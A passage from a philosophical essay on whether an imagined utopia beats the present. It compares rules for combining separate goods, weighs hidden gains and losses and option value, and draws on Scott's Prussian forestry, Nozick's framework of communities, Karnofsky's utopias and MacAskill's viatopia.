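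This result assumes that the mistakes are independent. If the same flaw in our thinking would cause all fifteen, so that we make either all of them or none, the chance of a catastrophe is only 5%. The true chance is probably between these two figures, though Williams thinks that fifteen questions are too few and that 95% is too confident for some of them. He also mentions a possibility that hardly anyone has considered, that each human brain might contain a second conscious mind, which the dominant one keeps from ever expressing itself.

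Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many moral outlooks see a catastrophe in the present but disagree about what it is. A religious believer may see it in widespread atheism, an opponent of abortion in the more than 70 million abortions a year, and a socialist in the alienation of workers. Their main example is the tens of billions of farm animals that live in misery every year. They think this suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human well-being, so the world today may be no better overall than it was centuries ago. They also note that past wrongs were often not obvious even to the victims.

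If something like this is true, Ruth's present deserves a lower score than she or the commissioners gave it. The commission's future may also deserve a lower score. Its description does not mention animals, so its citizens may eat as people do now, and there may be many more people. Williams applies his second argument to the reader's ideal society as well as to the actual one.

New powers would make new kinds of mistakes possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe how a future of abundance, freedom and peace could still fail badly. Its people might own conscious digital beings, or give them the vote and lose control of society to them. They might consider the most valuable experiences unnatural and ban them, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. Nearly everyone recognized as a person in such a world might still be pleased with the result.

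A rich and peaceful society would at least find it easier to correct a wrong once people recognized it. Linch (2019), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe (Summary)*, includes this among Williams's reasons for wanting societies to be flexible, since a very poor or war-torn country can't change its practices quickly. In a later comment, however, Linch is at least as worried about moral "anti-progress", in which a society does horrifying new things in the name of good. *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019), a blog reply to Williams, similarly objects that reform is as prone to moral error as leaving things alone. Revolutionaries who were sure of their new values have led societies into disaster, and constitutions are hard to amend partly to prevent this.

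### How far the unknowns cancel

Ruth and the commissioners can each point to something that the other can't see.

| | Unseen goods | Unseen evils |
|---|---|---|
| The present | What Ruth fears losing | Wrongs that everyone accepts |
| The commission's future | Whatever corresponds to poetry for the apes | Flaws that leave its citizens content |

If these were all mere possibilities, they would give nobody a reason to change sides. Suppose the unseen features of the future are equally likely to make it 40 points better or 40 points worse than its score. On average they add nothing. If the same is true of the present, the comparison depends on the goods and evils that people know about.

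But Ruth has more than a bare possibility. She has spent decades being needed, and she can say roughly what she would miss. The case for unseen future goods is that minds have room to grow and that earlier growth brought new goods. This argument has some force, but it doesn't make any particular good likely. It supports the claim that some possible future is wonderful much better than the claim that the commission's is. The commissioners have described a concrete utopia, and if they build exactly that, they may get only the bananas, whereas any good hidden in the present already exists.

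The commissioners could reply that their future gives people the health, leisure and long lives they would need to search for better things. This is fair, but people would find the future's unseen goods only if they kept looking for them, and contented people may stop looking.

Unseen evils are harder to weigh. History gives us better evidence that the present contains them than we have for unseen goods in the future, so Ruth can't treat the present as a safe choice. But this favors the commission's plan only if the plan would end those evils, and the commission can hardly promise that without knowing what they are. It has a stronger case on disease and poverty because, as the blog reply to Williams sensibly points out, people can be more confident about what causes suffering than about what brings joy. Ending tuberculosis would be good whatever else turned out to be true, and Ruth has never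 denied it.

The unknowns would also stop canceling if people could try the future and come back. In the example with 40 points either way, they would keep the gain if things went well and return if they went badly. If they lost nothing by returning, the gamble would be worth 20 points on average. For the same reason, waiting to learn more would have value if they could never return but could still adopt the plan later.

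This advantage depends on people noticing that things have gone badly. If a society engineered its citizens to be satisfied, they could have the option of going back for centuries without anyone wanting to use it. Even without such engineering, people who grew up in the commission's future might not notice that anything was wrong if nobody had told them what it was like to be needed.

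## How much one missing good lowers the value of the whole

If Ruth is right that being needed has final value, and that people in the commission's future have lost it without noticing, then that future is worse than its score suggests, but it may still be better than the present. Good health, long lives and free time might easily make up for one missing good, or they might be worth very little without it. To find out which, Ruth and the commissioners need a rule for combining the values of separate goods, which Hammerton found missing from Bostrom's book.

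### Four rules and five goods

The table gives invented scores from 0 to 1 for the present and for two versions of the commission's future.

| Good | Present | Utopia with all five goods | Utopia where nobody is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Friendship | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Knowledge | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Freedom | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Being needed | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |

The simplest rule is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score *x* by a weight *w* for how much that good matters and adds the results: *V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅. If each weight is 0.2, the present is worth 0.62 and the utopia where nobody is needed is worth 0.72. Ruth has found a real loss, but it lowers the total by only 0.18, while the other four goods together raise it by 0.28. She could still defend the present under this rule by arguing that being needed matters more than the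 other goods. If its weight were 0.3 and the other four shared the rest equally, the present would score slightly higher.

Some people think there is a minimum amount of each important good that a world must have. We can represent this by subtracting a penalty *p* from the weighted sum for every good below its minimum, so that *V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₅*x*₅ − *pk*, where *k* is the number of goods that fall short. With a minimum of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.2, the utopia where nobody is needed drops to 0.52, which is worse than the present. Any penalty above 0.1 would reverse the ranking. The weakness of this rule is that a tiny change can have a large effect. Raising a world's score on being needed from 0.29 to 0.30 would remove the whole penalty for that good.

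Multiplying the scores produces no such sudden drop. Here *V* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × *x*₃ × *x*₄ × *x*₅, so a zero on any good makes the whole worth nothing. Under this rule the present is worth only 0.084, but that still beats the utopia, which is worth zero because nobody in it is needed. The utopia would overtake the present again if it scored 0.13 on being needed. Promises between friends and expeditions without rescue machines might be enough to raise its score that far.

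Moore's principle of organic unities allows for cases that none of these formulas fits. We can add the whole's extra value, *c*, to the weighted sum, so that *V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₅*x*₅ + *c*, but this only records a judgment, because we can't work out *c* from the scores. The extra value can be positive or negative, and it can change with every combination of goods. A song may be better without a dull verse but spoiled without its last note, even though that note is worth almost nothing by itself.

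| Rule | Present | Utopia with all five | Utopia where nobody is needed | Better than the present without being needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Sum with minimums | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.52 | No |
| Product | 0.084 | 0.59 | 0 | No |
| Organic unity | 0.62 + *c*₁ | 0.90 + *c*₂ | 0.72 + *c*₃ | Only if *c*₁ exceeds *c*₃ by less than 0.10 |

Only the order within each row matters here. The rows use different scales, so the 0.084 does not mean the present is worse under a product than under a sum.

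Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its own properties, so each good has the same value of its own in every world, and only *c* changes with which other goods are present. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought we know the basic truths about what is good without inferring them from anything else, and he called attempts to argue for them from other propositions a sign of "confusion". He accepted that such intuitions could be wrong, but if Ruth judges that *c* is much lower in the utopia, the commissioners can do little except ask her to look at the two worlds again.

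### Multiplying instead of adding

Moorhouse and MacAskill propose modeling the value of a future as the product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so that one flaw could undo much of the value of an otherwise great future. For example, a future full of happy, free clones could still fall far short of the ideal because it would have so little diversity.

Under this model, a future can also fall far short of the best possible one without any glaring flaw. If ten factors matter and a future scores 0.8 on each, its value is 0.8^10, or about 11% of the maximum.

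| Score on each of ten factors | Share of the best possible value |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

A future with nine perfect scores and one score of 0.11 would be worth about the same as the future in the top row. Someone who knew only the total could not tell whether one good was almost missing or every good fell slightly short.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also multiply five independent random factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 0.03, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48. If 0.48 is the best people could realistically hope for, only about 1.5% of futures achieve at least half of that.

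An essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a collection on how to improve the long-term future, gives an example with six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. They average 0.78, but their product is 0.021. Raising the 0.03 to 0.9 would raise the product to 0.64.

Assuming that the five random scores are independent makes great futures look especially rare. A society that thinks carefully about animals may also think carefully about freedom. If all five scores rose and fell together, about 13% of futures would achieve half the value of the best one in a thousand.

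Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the model to a human life to make it plausible. Someone may have good friends, plenty of money and work she enjoys, but suffer from severe depression or chronic pain. She is only one problem away from one of the best lives anyone has today, yet her well-being may be much closer to the average. This is true to experience, but adding the values together could explain it too. Chronic pain makes it harder to enjoy friends and work, so it lowers several scores at once. Pain is also bad in itself, not just the absence of a good. Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare the model to personal wealth, which is distributed roughly as we would expect if many factors multiplied together. That is a fact about how people get rich, and it gives little reason to think that final values multiply.

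The result also depends on how finely we divide the factors. If health scores 0.8 and we split it into physical and mental health, each scoring 0.8, health now contributes 0.64 to the product although nobody has become sicker. A weighted sum avoids this problem if we split the weight as well. A product can avoid it the same way if we raise each score to a power that serves as its weight, with the powers adding up to 1. But then ten scores of 0.8 give a total of 0.8 instead of 0.11, though a single score of zero would still make the whole worthless.

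Both versions rank futures in the same order when the factors have equal powers, so we need more than a ranking to decide whether such a future is worth 0.8 or 0.11. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by comparing gambles. They assign 0 to extinction and 1 to the best feasible future, which humanity would achieve only if things went exceptionally well. A future is worth 0.11 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with an 11% chance of the best feasible future and an 89% chance of extinction.

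Most people would probably much rather have a future that scored 0.8 on everything than take that gamble, and this preference counts against the simple product. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitive. It implies that we should prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. They add that a gamble can have more value and still be wrong to take, for example because it imposes a huge risk on other people.

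### Common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill test their view on a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that does not harm others and can choose among many groups and cultures. Science keeps advancing safely, bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and artificial beings suffer very little.

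Common-sense utopia is much like the future that did best in Karnofsky's survey, but with better treatment of animals. Many people would think it close to the best possible future because they believe wealth and freedom are nearly enough for a great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this belief easygoing liberalism. They think common-sense utopia could still have lost most of the value it might have had.

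A future society might, for example, get well-being wrong. Today, the main theories of well-being mostly agree about how to help someone, because money, health and education tend to bring pleasure, satisfy wants and support friendship and knowledge. People who could design new kinds of minds would have to choose between the theories, and no choice would be safe on all of them. Filling the future with minds in constant bliss that never learn or decide anything would be a disaster if friendship and knowledge have final value. Filling it with rich lives of effort and discovery would waste resources if only pleasure has final value, because those resources could have produced far more bliss.

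Common-sense utopia might also be too small. On the total view in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's well-being, so a galaxy of happy people could be billions of times better than one happy solar system. People in common-sense utopia would have no reason to feel anything was wrong, since adding strangers elsewhere would not improve their own lives.

### Which moral views are demanding

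Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view fussy if it counts very few futures as mostly great, which means achieving more than half the value of the best feasible future. They sort views by how value grows with resources and by how good and bad things combine.

| How the view measures value | What a mostly great future needs |
|---|---|
| Value grows in proportion to resources, with no upper limit | Nearly all the resources humanity could reach, put to almost the best use |
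| The value of the whole universe has an upper limit | Much the same |
| Humanity's contribution has a low upper limit, and good and bad things count separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere |
| Humanity's contribution has a low upper limit, and bad things are subtracted from good ones first | Enough good left over after the subtraction |

On the view in the top row, filling the Milky Way with an ideal society would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies. An upper limit on the value of the universe makes little practical difference, because the universe is so large that everything humans do would cover only a tiny stretch of the value curve, which is almost straight over that stretch because the curve is smooth.

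A limit on humanity's own contribution makes more difference. Suppose *x* units of good are worth 1 − 1/2^*x*, so that each extra unit adds half as much as the one before and the total never reaches 1. Suppose also that *x* units of bad subtract the same amount. One future contains 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another contains 5 units of good and none of bad. If good and bad count separately, the first future is worth 0.999 − 0.5, or about 0.5, and the second is worth 0.97. If we instead subtract the bad units from the good ones before calculating the value, the first future has 9 units left and is worth 0.998, so it is better than the second.

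Counting good and evil separately therefore makes a view very sensitive to small amounts of evil in a very large future. Subtracting evil from good first makes the view easygoing, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think this has a strange result. A million galaxies of good and a million galaxies of evil of equal weight would cancel out, leaving a future no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star could then make the future mostly great.

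They conclude that most plausible moral views are fussy. Their argument covers only views that can rank every pair of uncertain futures and assign them numbers, and they grant that some reasonable views cannot. The argument also supports Ruth less than it may seem to, because a view can rate the commission's future very low for reasons unrelated to being needed, such as that it covers only one planet or that a few people in it still suffer.

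### A small share of a very large amount

A future worth 1% of the best possible could still be a good place to live, because the percentage depends on how valuable the best possible future is. Suppose the present is worth 10 units, common-sense utopia 1,000 and the best feasible future 1,000,000. Common-sense utopia is then worth only 0.1% as much as the best feasible future, but a hundred times as much as the present. If another missing good halved its value, it would still be worth fifty times as much as the present.

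The people in common-sense utopia are just as happy whether or not something a thousand times better was possible. A future may achieve only a low fraction of the best possible value because much more could have existed, even if nothing is wrong with the lives that did. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this, writing that futures far short of the best could still be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms". MacAskill similarly suggests that the gap between today's world and common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the gap between common-sense utopia and the best feasible futures. He thinks that if humanity survives, it should expect a future less than 10% as good as it could be.

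Their language can still mislead. A score of 0.001 sounds like failure, and saying that a future loses almost all its value makes it sound as though someone took something from the people in it. Ruth asked whether the commission's future is better than the present. We can't answer her using the future's fraction of the best possible value unless we also know the present's fraction.

These fractions differ greatly between moral views. In one illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001 on a view with no upper limit on value and 0.8 on two views with a limit. Common-sense utopia is better than extinction on all three views, but the figures don't show how it compares with Ruth's world.

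### Futures worse than nothing

A more basic fault of the simple product is that it can't give any future a negative value if every factor lies between 0 and 1. But a future could contain so much misery that an empty universe would be better. The simple product would score a galaxy of tortured minds about the same as a lifeless one.

Letting every factor go below zero doesn't fix this. If misery and slavery each score −0.5, their product is +0.25, so two evils together count as something good. It works better to let only one factor be negative. On the total view, value is the number of lives multiplied by their average well-being, and only the average can be negative. This matters in practice because, if every factor must be positive, making a civilization larger always looks like an improvement, even when its people are miserable and growth adds to the misery.

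MacAskill replies that his essays are mostly about making good futures better. He says risks of enormous suffering deserve serious attention and might be the top priority on some values. In draft work he estimates that suffering should count roughly four to ten times as much as comparable happiness, but he also expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones. His essay with Moorhouse gives the worst feasible future a value of −1 on some views and −10,000 on another, so it does not use the simple product throughout.

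This is a reasonable defense of using the product to illustrate fragility among good futures. But it doesn't justify using the product to compare the commission's future with the present, because the present contains a great deal of suffering and the commission's future may contain some that nobody has noticed.

### A future without boredom

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that losing a single value could make the future worthless. He is thinking of powerful artificial minds that might one day control the future and whose values might differ from ours. He imagines one that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.

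In another of his examples, a mind values the feelings people enjoy but not what the feelings are about. It feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. He also imagines the reverse, a machine that makes real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though he isn't sure this is possible. He writes that "a single blow" can shatter all value, but adds that only some blows would.

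Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of beings whose pleasures he could not understand, and he thinks the future will look like that if things go well. But he claims that this kind of future will not come about by itself if the minds that shape it do not value it.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind needs only a limited sort of boredom. It has to stop repeating methods that fail, or it will never reach its goals, but once it has found a good enough option, it can repeat that option forever. People also want novelty for its own sake, which he thinks is a peculiarity of how humans evolved.

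His example depends on how much control the mind has as well as on the value it lacks. If the people of Ruth's town stopped caring about variety, they would still have plenty of it for a while, because their tastes and jobs differ and nobody plans every hour. Variety disappears completely only when something powerful enough selects the single best hour and replaces all the others with it. An omission is therefore more dangerous in a list that planners use to design a future than in one they use to describe it. If the commissioners tried to maximize their score, they would have no reason to devote resources to being needed, and they would have a reason to remove it wherever it got in the way.

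It is also unclear how small an error must be to count as slight. Leaving boredom out of a written list of values barely changes the list but has an enormous effect on what the mind does. Caring 10% less about novelty is also a small change, and might have hardly any effect. If the value of the whole is the product of the separate goods, lowering one factor by 10% lowers the total by 10%, while setting it to zero makes the total zero. Value could be fragile when a good disappears and fairly robust when people merely misjudge its importance.

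Even the endless replay may not be worthless. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only final value would say that the millionth repetition is as good as the first, provided it feels the same. The mind living that future is not bored, even though it looks dull to us. Yudkowsky would answer that variety matters whether or not anyone misses it, as Ruth says about being needed. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow that a world without variety is worth nothing.

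His example of feelings without real achievements is close to Nozick's experience machine, and surveys about the machine give little sign that most people think life in it loses nearly all its value. Half of De Brigard's small Monaco group chose to stay in the machine, which makes little sense if they thought a life without real achievements was worthless. Yet nearly everyone in Rowland's survey preferred reality when happiness was equal. A weighted sum explains both results, since reality can add value without outweighing everything else.

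### Reasons for choosing a rule

The rules differ on whether a good matters more to people who already have other goods. Suppose a person's score for being needed rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If her other four scores are 0.9, the product rises by 0.13. If they are 0.3, it rises by less than 0.002. A weighted sum rises by 0.04 in both cases. The product therefore implies that the same increase is worth about eighty times as much to the person with high scores as to the person with low ones. This is hard to believe, because a prisoner in poor health who teaches his cellmate to read seems to gain at least as much from being needed as a healthy and popular person would.

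The product works better for consciousness. If nobody in a world is conscious, more health, more knowledge and better music can't make up for it, because nobody is there to benefit. Other goods seem to depend on consciousness, while friendship and knowledge seem able to partly make up for each other. We could combine both ideas by writing *V* = *C* × (*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₅*x*₅), where *C* is 0 if nobody is conscious and 1 otherwise. Consciousness would then be the only good whose loss alone would destroy all value.

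Organic unity can match any of these judgments, since we can always choose a value of *c* that gives the answer we want. This makes it hard to refute but also less useful. Ruth could reduce the problem by committing in advance to how much worse a world would be without friendship, without knowledge and without both, and then checking whether her answers for other combinations follow any pattern. If adding the separate losses usually gave about the right answer, she would have a reason to use a sum and explain any exceptions one at a time.

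Ruth probably knows retired people whom nobody depends on any more but who sing in the choir and seem content, and she is unlikely to think their lives are worth nothing. This suggests that being needed is one of several goods in a single life. But these people live in a town where others are still needed, and many of them were needed for most of their lives. Ruth could judge single lives by a weighted sum and still hold that a whole world should not fall below some minimum. She would then have to explain to the commissioners why it matters so much more when the last few people stop being needed than when all the others did.

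## Choosing while some values remain unidentified

Ruth may never find out how much being needed matters to a whole world, and the commissioners may never know whether their list of goods is complete, but they still have to vote. They would keep tuberculosis forever if they refused every change until the list was complete, but if they ignored whatever the list left out, they would have to accept any future that scored well on it.

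### How large a hidden loss would have to be

Suppose the present is worth 100 and the commission's future scores 140, so the known gain, *G*, is 40. Suppose the future also has a probability *p* of a hidden loss of size *h*, which would lower its value to 140 − *h*. On average, this possibility lowers the future's value by *ph*. Commissioners who care only about the average result should make the change when *G* > *ph*.

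With *p* at 0.25, the loss would have to exceed 160 to reverse the choice, because 0.25 × 160 = 40.

| Chance of a hidden loss | Size of loss that would reverse the choice |
|---|---|
| 5% | more than 800 |
| 10% | more than 400 |
| 25% | more than 160 |
| 60% | more than 67 |
| 100% | more than 40 |

A loss of 160 would put the future at −20. If 0 stands for an empty world, then at 25% Ruth can defend her no vote only by claiming that the future might be worse than no world at all. She would do better to argue that the chance of a hidden loss is higher than 25%. When the commissioners took her unease into account, they put the chance that they had forgotten something important at 60%. At 60%, a loss of 67 is enough to support her vote. That would leave the future at 73, which could still be pleasant to live in.

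The future may have hidden gains too. If there is a probability *q* of an unexpected good worth *g*, the commissioners should make the change when *G* + *qg* > *ph*. With *q* at 0.2 and *g* at 100, the left side rises to 60, so at *p* = 0.25 the loss *h* must exceed 240 to justify rejecting the change.

The calculation prevents either side from winning just by pointing to a possibility. Ruth has to estimate how likely her loss is and how bad it would be, and the commissioners can't treat a good as worthless just because nobody has named it. But the estimates come from the people who disagree. Changing *p* from 25% to 60% can change the verdict, and there is no record of past utopias from which to work out the right figure.

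Choosing the option with the highest average value can also mean taking gambles that many people would refuse. Suppose Ruth and the commissioners multiply the values of separate goods, so that losing one could make the whole future worthless. A one-in-four chance of a worthless future and a three-in-four chance of one worth 140 average 105, which is better than 100. The commissioners would therefore have to risk everything for a small average improvement, which is especially hard to accept if nobody could undo the result.

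### What it is worth to be able to go back

Option value is the extra value a choice has because it leaves people free to choose differently once they know more. Suppose the possible loss is 200. If the change is permanent, its average value is 40 − 50 = −10, so the commissioners should refuse it.

Now suppose they are planning for a century and can try the new way of life for the first ten years. If it has no hidden loss, they keep it and gain 40. If it has one, a full century of it would be 160 worse than the present, but they find out after ten years and go back, having lost 16. On average the trial is worth 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 16 = 26, which is 36 more than if they could not go back.

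This assumes they would notice the loss. If they would notice it with probability *d*, the trial is worth −10 + 36*d*, so it is better than refusing only if *d* is more than about 28%. They must also still be able to return. After ten years without patients, many nurses would remember how to dress a wound, but after sixty years somebody would have to learn it from books.

### The foresters of Prussia and Saxony

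In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes planners who could not easily undo what they had done. Officials in Prussia and Saxony developed scientific forestry between about 1765 and 1800, and they valued a forest mainly by the yearly revenue from its timber. To estimate the timber, one forester sent assistants through a sample plot with boxes of nails in five colors, one for each size of tree. They put a nail of the matching color in every tree, and the nails left in the boxes showed how many trees of each size there were.

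The tables left out leaves for fodder, bark for medicines and tanning, and the forest's place in worship. These omissions did little harm while the tables only described the forest. But foresters then began to make forests resemble the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted one species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows.

The first crop was a great success, but it took up to eighty years to mature, and trouble became obvious only after foresters had planted the second. Scott quotes an estimate that wood production fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. He explains that the first crop had depended on soil built up by the old mixed forest, and that clearing away dead wood and undergrowth had removed the insects, birds and mammals that helped renew it. Foresters tried to repair the damage by putting up nesting boxes and raising ant colonies, with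 mixed results.

Later evidence makes the fall in yields look less widespread than Scott suggests. *Evidence of productivity changes*, a review from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, reports that signs of decline appeared in Germany in the 1920s but later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem. Evans, in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, attributes much of the trouble in Saxony to planting spruce on unsuitable sites. Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2014), in *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870*, found that stands of spruce and beech were adding volume 10 to 30 percent faster than in 1960. The soil may still have been damaged, since extra nutrients from the air and rain may have made up for the loss.

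Foresters have also repaired a loss of this kind. In South Australia, the second crop of pine grew about 30 percent less than the first. Researchers traced the drop to weeds and to methods, such as burning, that removed organic matter from the ground. According to the FAO review, foresters changed their methods and planted better stock, and later crops now outgrow the first.

Jönsson (2024), in *Historical perspectives on forestry science and monocultures*, notes that some foresters were warning about disease and poor soil in single-species German forests by the 1880s. In the 1920s the Swedish forest scientist Henrik Hesselman complained of trees "standing like soldiers in straight lines", though he wanted high yields as much as anyone. A planner can be warned by members of his own profession and still have to decide whether to believe them.

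The overlooked functions in this case were instrumental. Trees grow better with insects and rotting wood, so losing these eventually affected the one number the foresters cared about. If being needed has only final value, its loss need not lower any score on the commission's list. The peasants' losses are a closer parallel. They lost grazing, food and medicines as soon as the spruce was planted, and they knew this before the second crop, but they didn't draw up the tables.

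### Small steps

The commissioners can use Karnofsky's range from conservative to radical utopias to choose how much to change. Between the two ends, he places a world where nobody has to work for food or medical care, and people make far more ambitious art and games than they do now. A "song" in this world might start with a simulation in which the listener lives the first fifty years of someone's life, including a marriage that slowly fails. Soon after the divorce, the listener walks into a bar and hears a band play music that perfectly fits the moment. In Karnofsky's more radical version, practices like meditation have made nearly everyone much calmer and less jealous. He finds this version less appealing in the usual ways, although its people suffer less.

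Moving towards the radical end tends to increase the known gain, but it also removes more of what people have now, which makes a hidden loss more likely. Karnofsky expects people to improve the world through many separate decisions, and doesn't think anyone should pick a point on the range and build it. For example, great calm might become easy to attain, and many people might choose it. Others might then decide that it was making the world much less interesting, and some would go without it.

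He anticipates an objection much like Ruth's, that working on art, games and science is less meaningful than saving lives. He answers that most people today don't save lives, and that those who do seem no happier or more fulfilled than anyone else. The second claim is only his impression, and his answer misses part of Ruth's point. If being needed has final value, it can make a nurse's life better without making her happier than her neighbors.

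Small steps would let people notice a loss while they could still turn back, but they can also change the standard people use to judge the result. Suppose the amount that people in Ruth's town depend on each other falls by 5% a year. People probably wouldn't notice the change from one year to the next, but after thirty years only about 21% would be left. By then, many of the people judging the change would have grown up depending little on each other, and they may have adapted their wants to what they have. Karnofsky imagines someone who comes to accept three centuries of gradual change. She might accept it because the changes were good or because she had forgotten what she used to care about.

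German farming shows that people can notice problems along the way and still carry on. Uekoetter (2011), in *The Magic of One*, argues that German farmers came to grow single crops through many small steps, without a utopian plan. After the First World War, experts urged farmers to use large amounts of ammonium fertilizer on exhausted land. Average rye and barley harvests in 1925–27 were still only 81% of their 1911–13 level. In many places the fertilizer made the soil acidic, and many farmers lost faith in the chemists. Single crops spread despite doubts among farmers, advisers and scientists, most quickly after the Second World War.

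One reply is that the commissioners can protect the standard. Before the first step, they could ask people like Ruth to write down what they would regard as a loss, then compare each stage with that record as well as with the year before. They could also let some towns change later than others, so people could visit a place that still had what theirs had given up. Neither measure would force anyone to act on what they learned.

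A changed standard may also be a better one. Many people once recoiled from interracial marriage, and their descendants were right to stop. To tell learning from forgetting, the commissioners could ask whether people who have changed their minds can still describe what they used to value and explain why they were wrong. Someone who says "I thought I would miss being needed, but I was really lonely" has learned something. If people have no idea what Ruth is talking about, they may only have forgotten what they used to value.

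### Many communities

Scott compares a varied forest to a merchant's fleet. A merchant who doesn't know what the seas will be like is less likely to lose everything if she sends ships of many designs. Nozick's utopia spreads the risk in a similar way. The Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, explains in *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) that Nozick thinks people differ too much for any one community to be ideal for everyone. He therefore proposes a framework in which people can start their own communities and try different ways of living.

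In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick contrasts design devices with filter devices. A designer works out one plan and builds it, while someone using a filter starts with many possibilities and throws out those that fail. Nozick thinks filters suit people who don't know exactly what they are looking for. Ruth can't design a world that contains everything she values because she doesn't know exactly what that includes, but after living in a town, she might recognize that it lacked something.

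Karnofsky imagines a version with four doors, set in a future where human minds can run on computers. Every citizen starts in a waiting room. The first door leads to today's world without its obvious evils, the second to constant pleasure, and the other two to the worlds of ambitious art, one with the extra calm and one without. Anyone may design another world and add a door to it. Citizens also choose how they will reconsider their decision. One might remember the waiting room and return at any time by silently reciting a code. Another might forget the room but be returned there after ten years, free to resume her life or try another door. People live long enough to spend about two ordinary lifetimes behind each door.

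Karnofsky finds this arrangement somewhat plausible and satisfying, though he wouldn't say that of any of the four worlds by itself. The arrangement would also help with finding a competent judge, because someone could live a full life in each of two worlds before choosing between them.

Ruth would need a fifth door, to a world where some people are ill. If her patients remember their codes, they can leave and be cured, so they need her only because they choose to stay. If they have forgotten the waiting room, they really need her, but they may be in pain for ten years with no way to leave. In Karnofsky's version, those who remember the room can't reliably convince the others that it exists. Every citizen in his story begins by choosing a door, which avoids the question of children born behind one.

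Free choice can also destroy goods that people have to maintain together. In an invented example, a village has 100 people, and the value of living there, for each of them, equals the number who stay. Life elsewhere is worth 110 to 25 of the villagers, whom it would suit very well, and 80 to the rest. Those 25 leave. Staying is then worth only 75 to each of the others, so they leave too.

| | While everyone stays | After everyone leaves | Total change |
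|---|---|---|---|
| The 25 who leave first | 100 each | 110 each | +250 |
| The other 75 | 100 each | 80 each | −1,500 |

Everyone chose freely and sensibly, but most of the villagers ended up worse off. A choir, a minority language or a habit of helping neighbors could disappear in the same way.

A defender of Nozick has two good replies. Nozick allows communities to adopt strict rules for their own members, so the villagers could have agreed in advance to stay for twenty years. Or the 75 could have paid the 25 to stay, at a cost of less than 4 each. But a rule against leaving weakens the safeguard that made the framework attractive, since people can no longer leave when they find that something is missing. And people will make rules or payments to protect a good only if they know they have it, so if the villagers had never noticed how much their neighbors' help was worth, nobody would have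 offered to pay for it.

Some goods also depend on what happens in every community. Karnofsky observes that some people want to end economic inequality and others want to preserve it. An egalitarian who lives in an equal town may still object to a rich town nearby. Karnofsky acknowledges that even a world with many kinds of communities to choose from might not suit everyone.

### Stopping at a safe place first

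MacAskill thinks it would be a great mistake to commit now to one vision of the future, but also that solving problems one by one is not enough. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organization Forethought, he proposes aiming for viatopia, which he defines as an intermediate stage at which society is on course for one of the best futures it could have, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares humanity to people lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

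The idea grew out of the "long reflection" that he and the philosopher Toby Ord had promoted, a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what a good life and a good society would be. He now regards the long reflection as one form viatopia might take. His provisional list of what such a society needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and very little risk of catastrophe. The society would also keep many futures possible and encourage people to reflect on their values. Most of these things would be useful whatever people later decided to aim for. He is thinking particularly of machines far more intelligent than people, because he expects them to bring many huge problems at once.

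The commissioners could adopt this approach by postponing any decision about the final shape of their future, but this would prolong illness and poverty. Suppose the known gain of 40 would be spread evenly over a century, so that a ten-year wait gives up 4 of it, and that ten years of study would settle whether there is a hidden loss. If *p* is 0.25, waiting is worth 0.75 × 36 = 27, while going ahead permanently now is worth 40 − 0.25*h*. Waiting is therefore better only if the possible loss, *h*, is greater than 52. If the study would settle nothing, waiting would bring no benefit.

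These averages also don't show who is harmed by the delay. Someone who dies of tuberculosis in the fourth year gains nothing from a better plan in the tenth. People who expect to live comfortably through a long period of reflection may be too ready to recommend it.

MacAskill could answer that a society can postpone its final decision without delaying medical progress. Abundance and scientific knowledge are already on his list, so people could end most poverty and disease while still debating what to do next. This answers much of the objection, but some conflict remains. He asks whether humanity should speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and we can't work out from the concept of viatopia alone how many years of disease a given amount of wisdom is worth.

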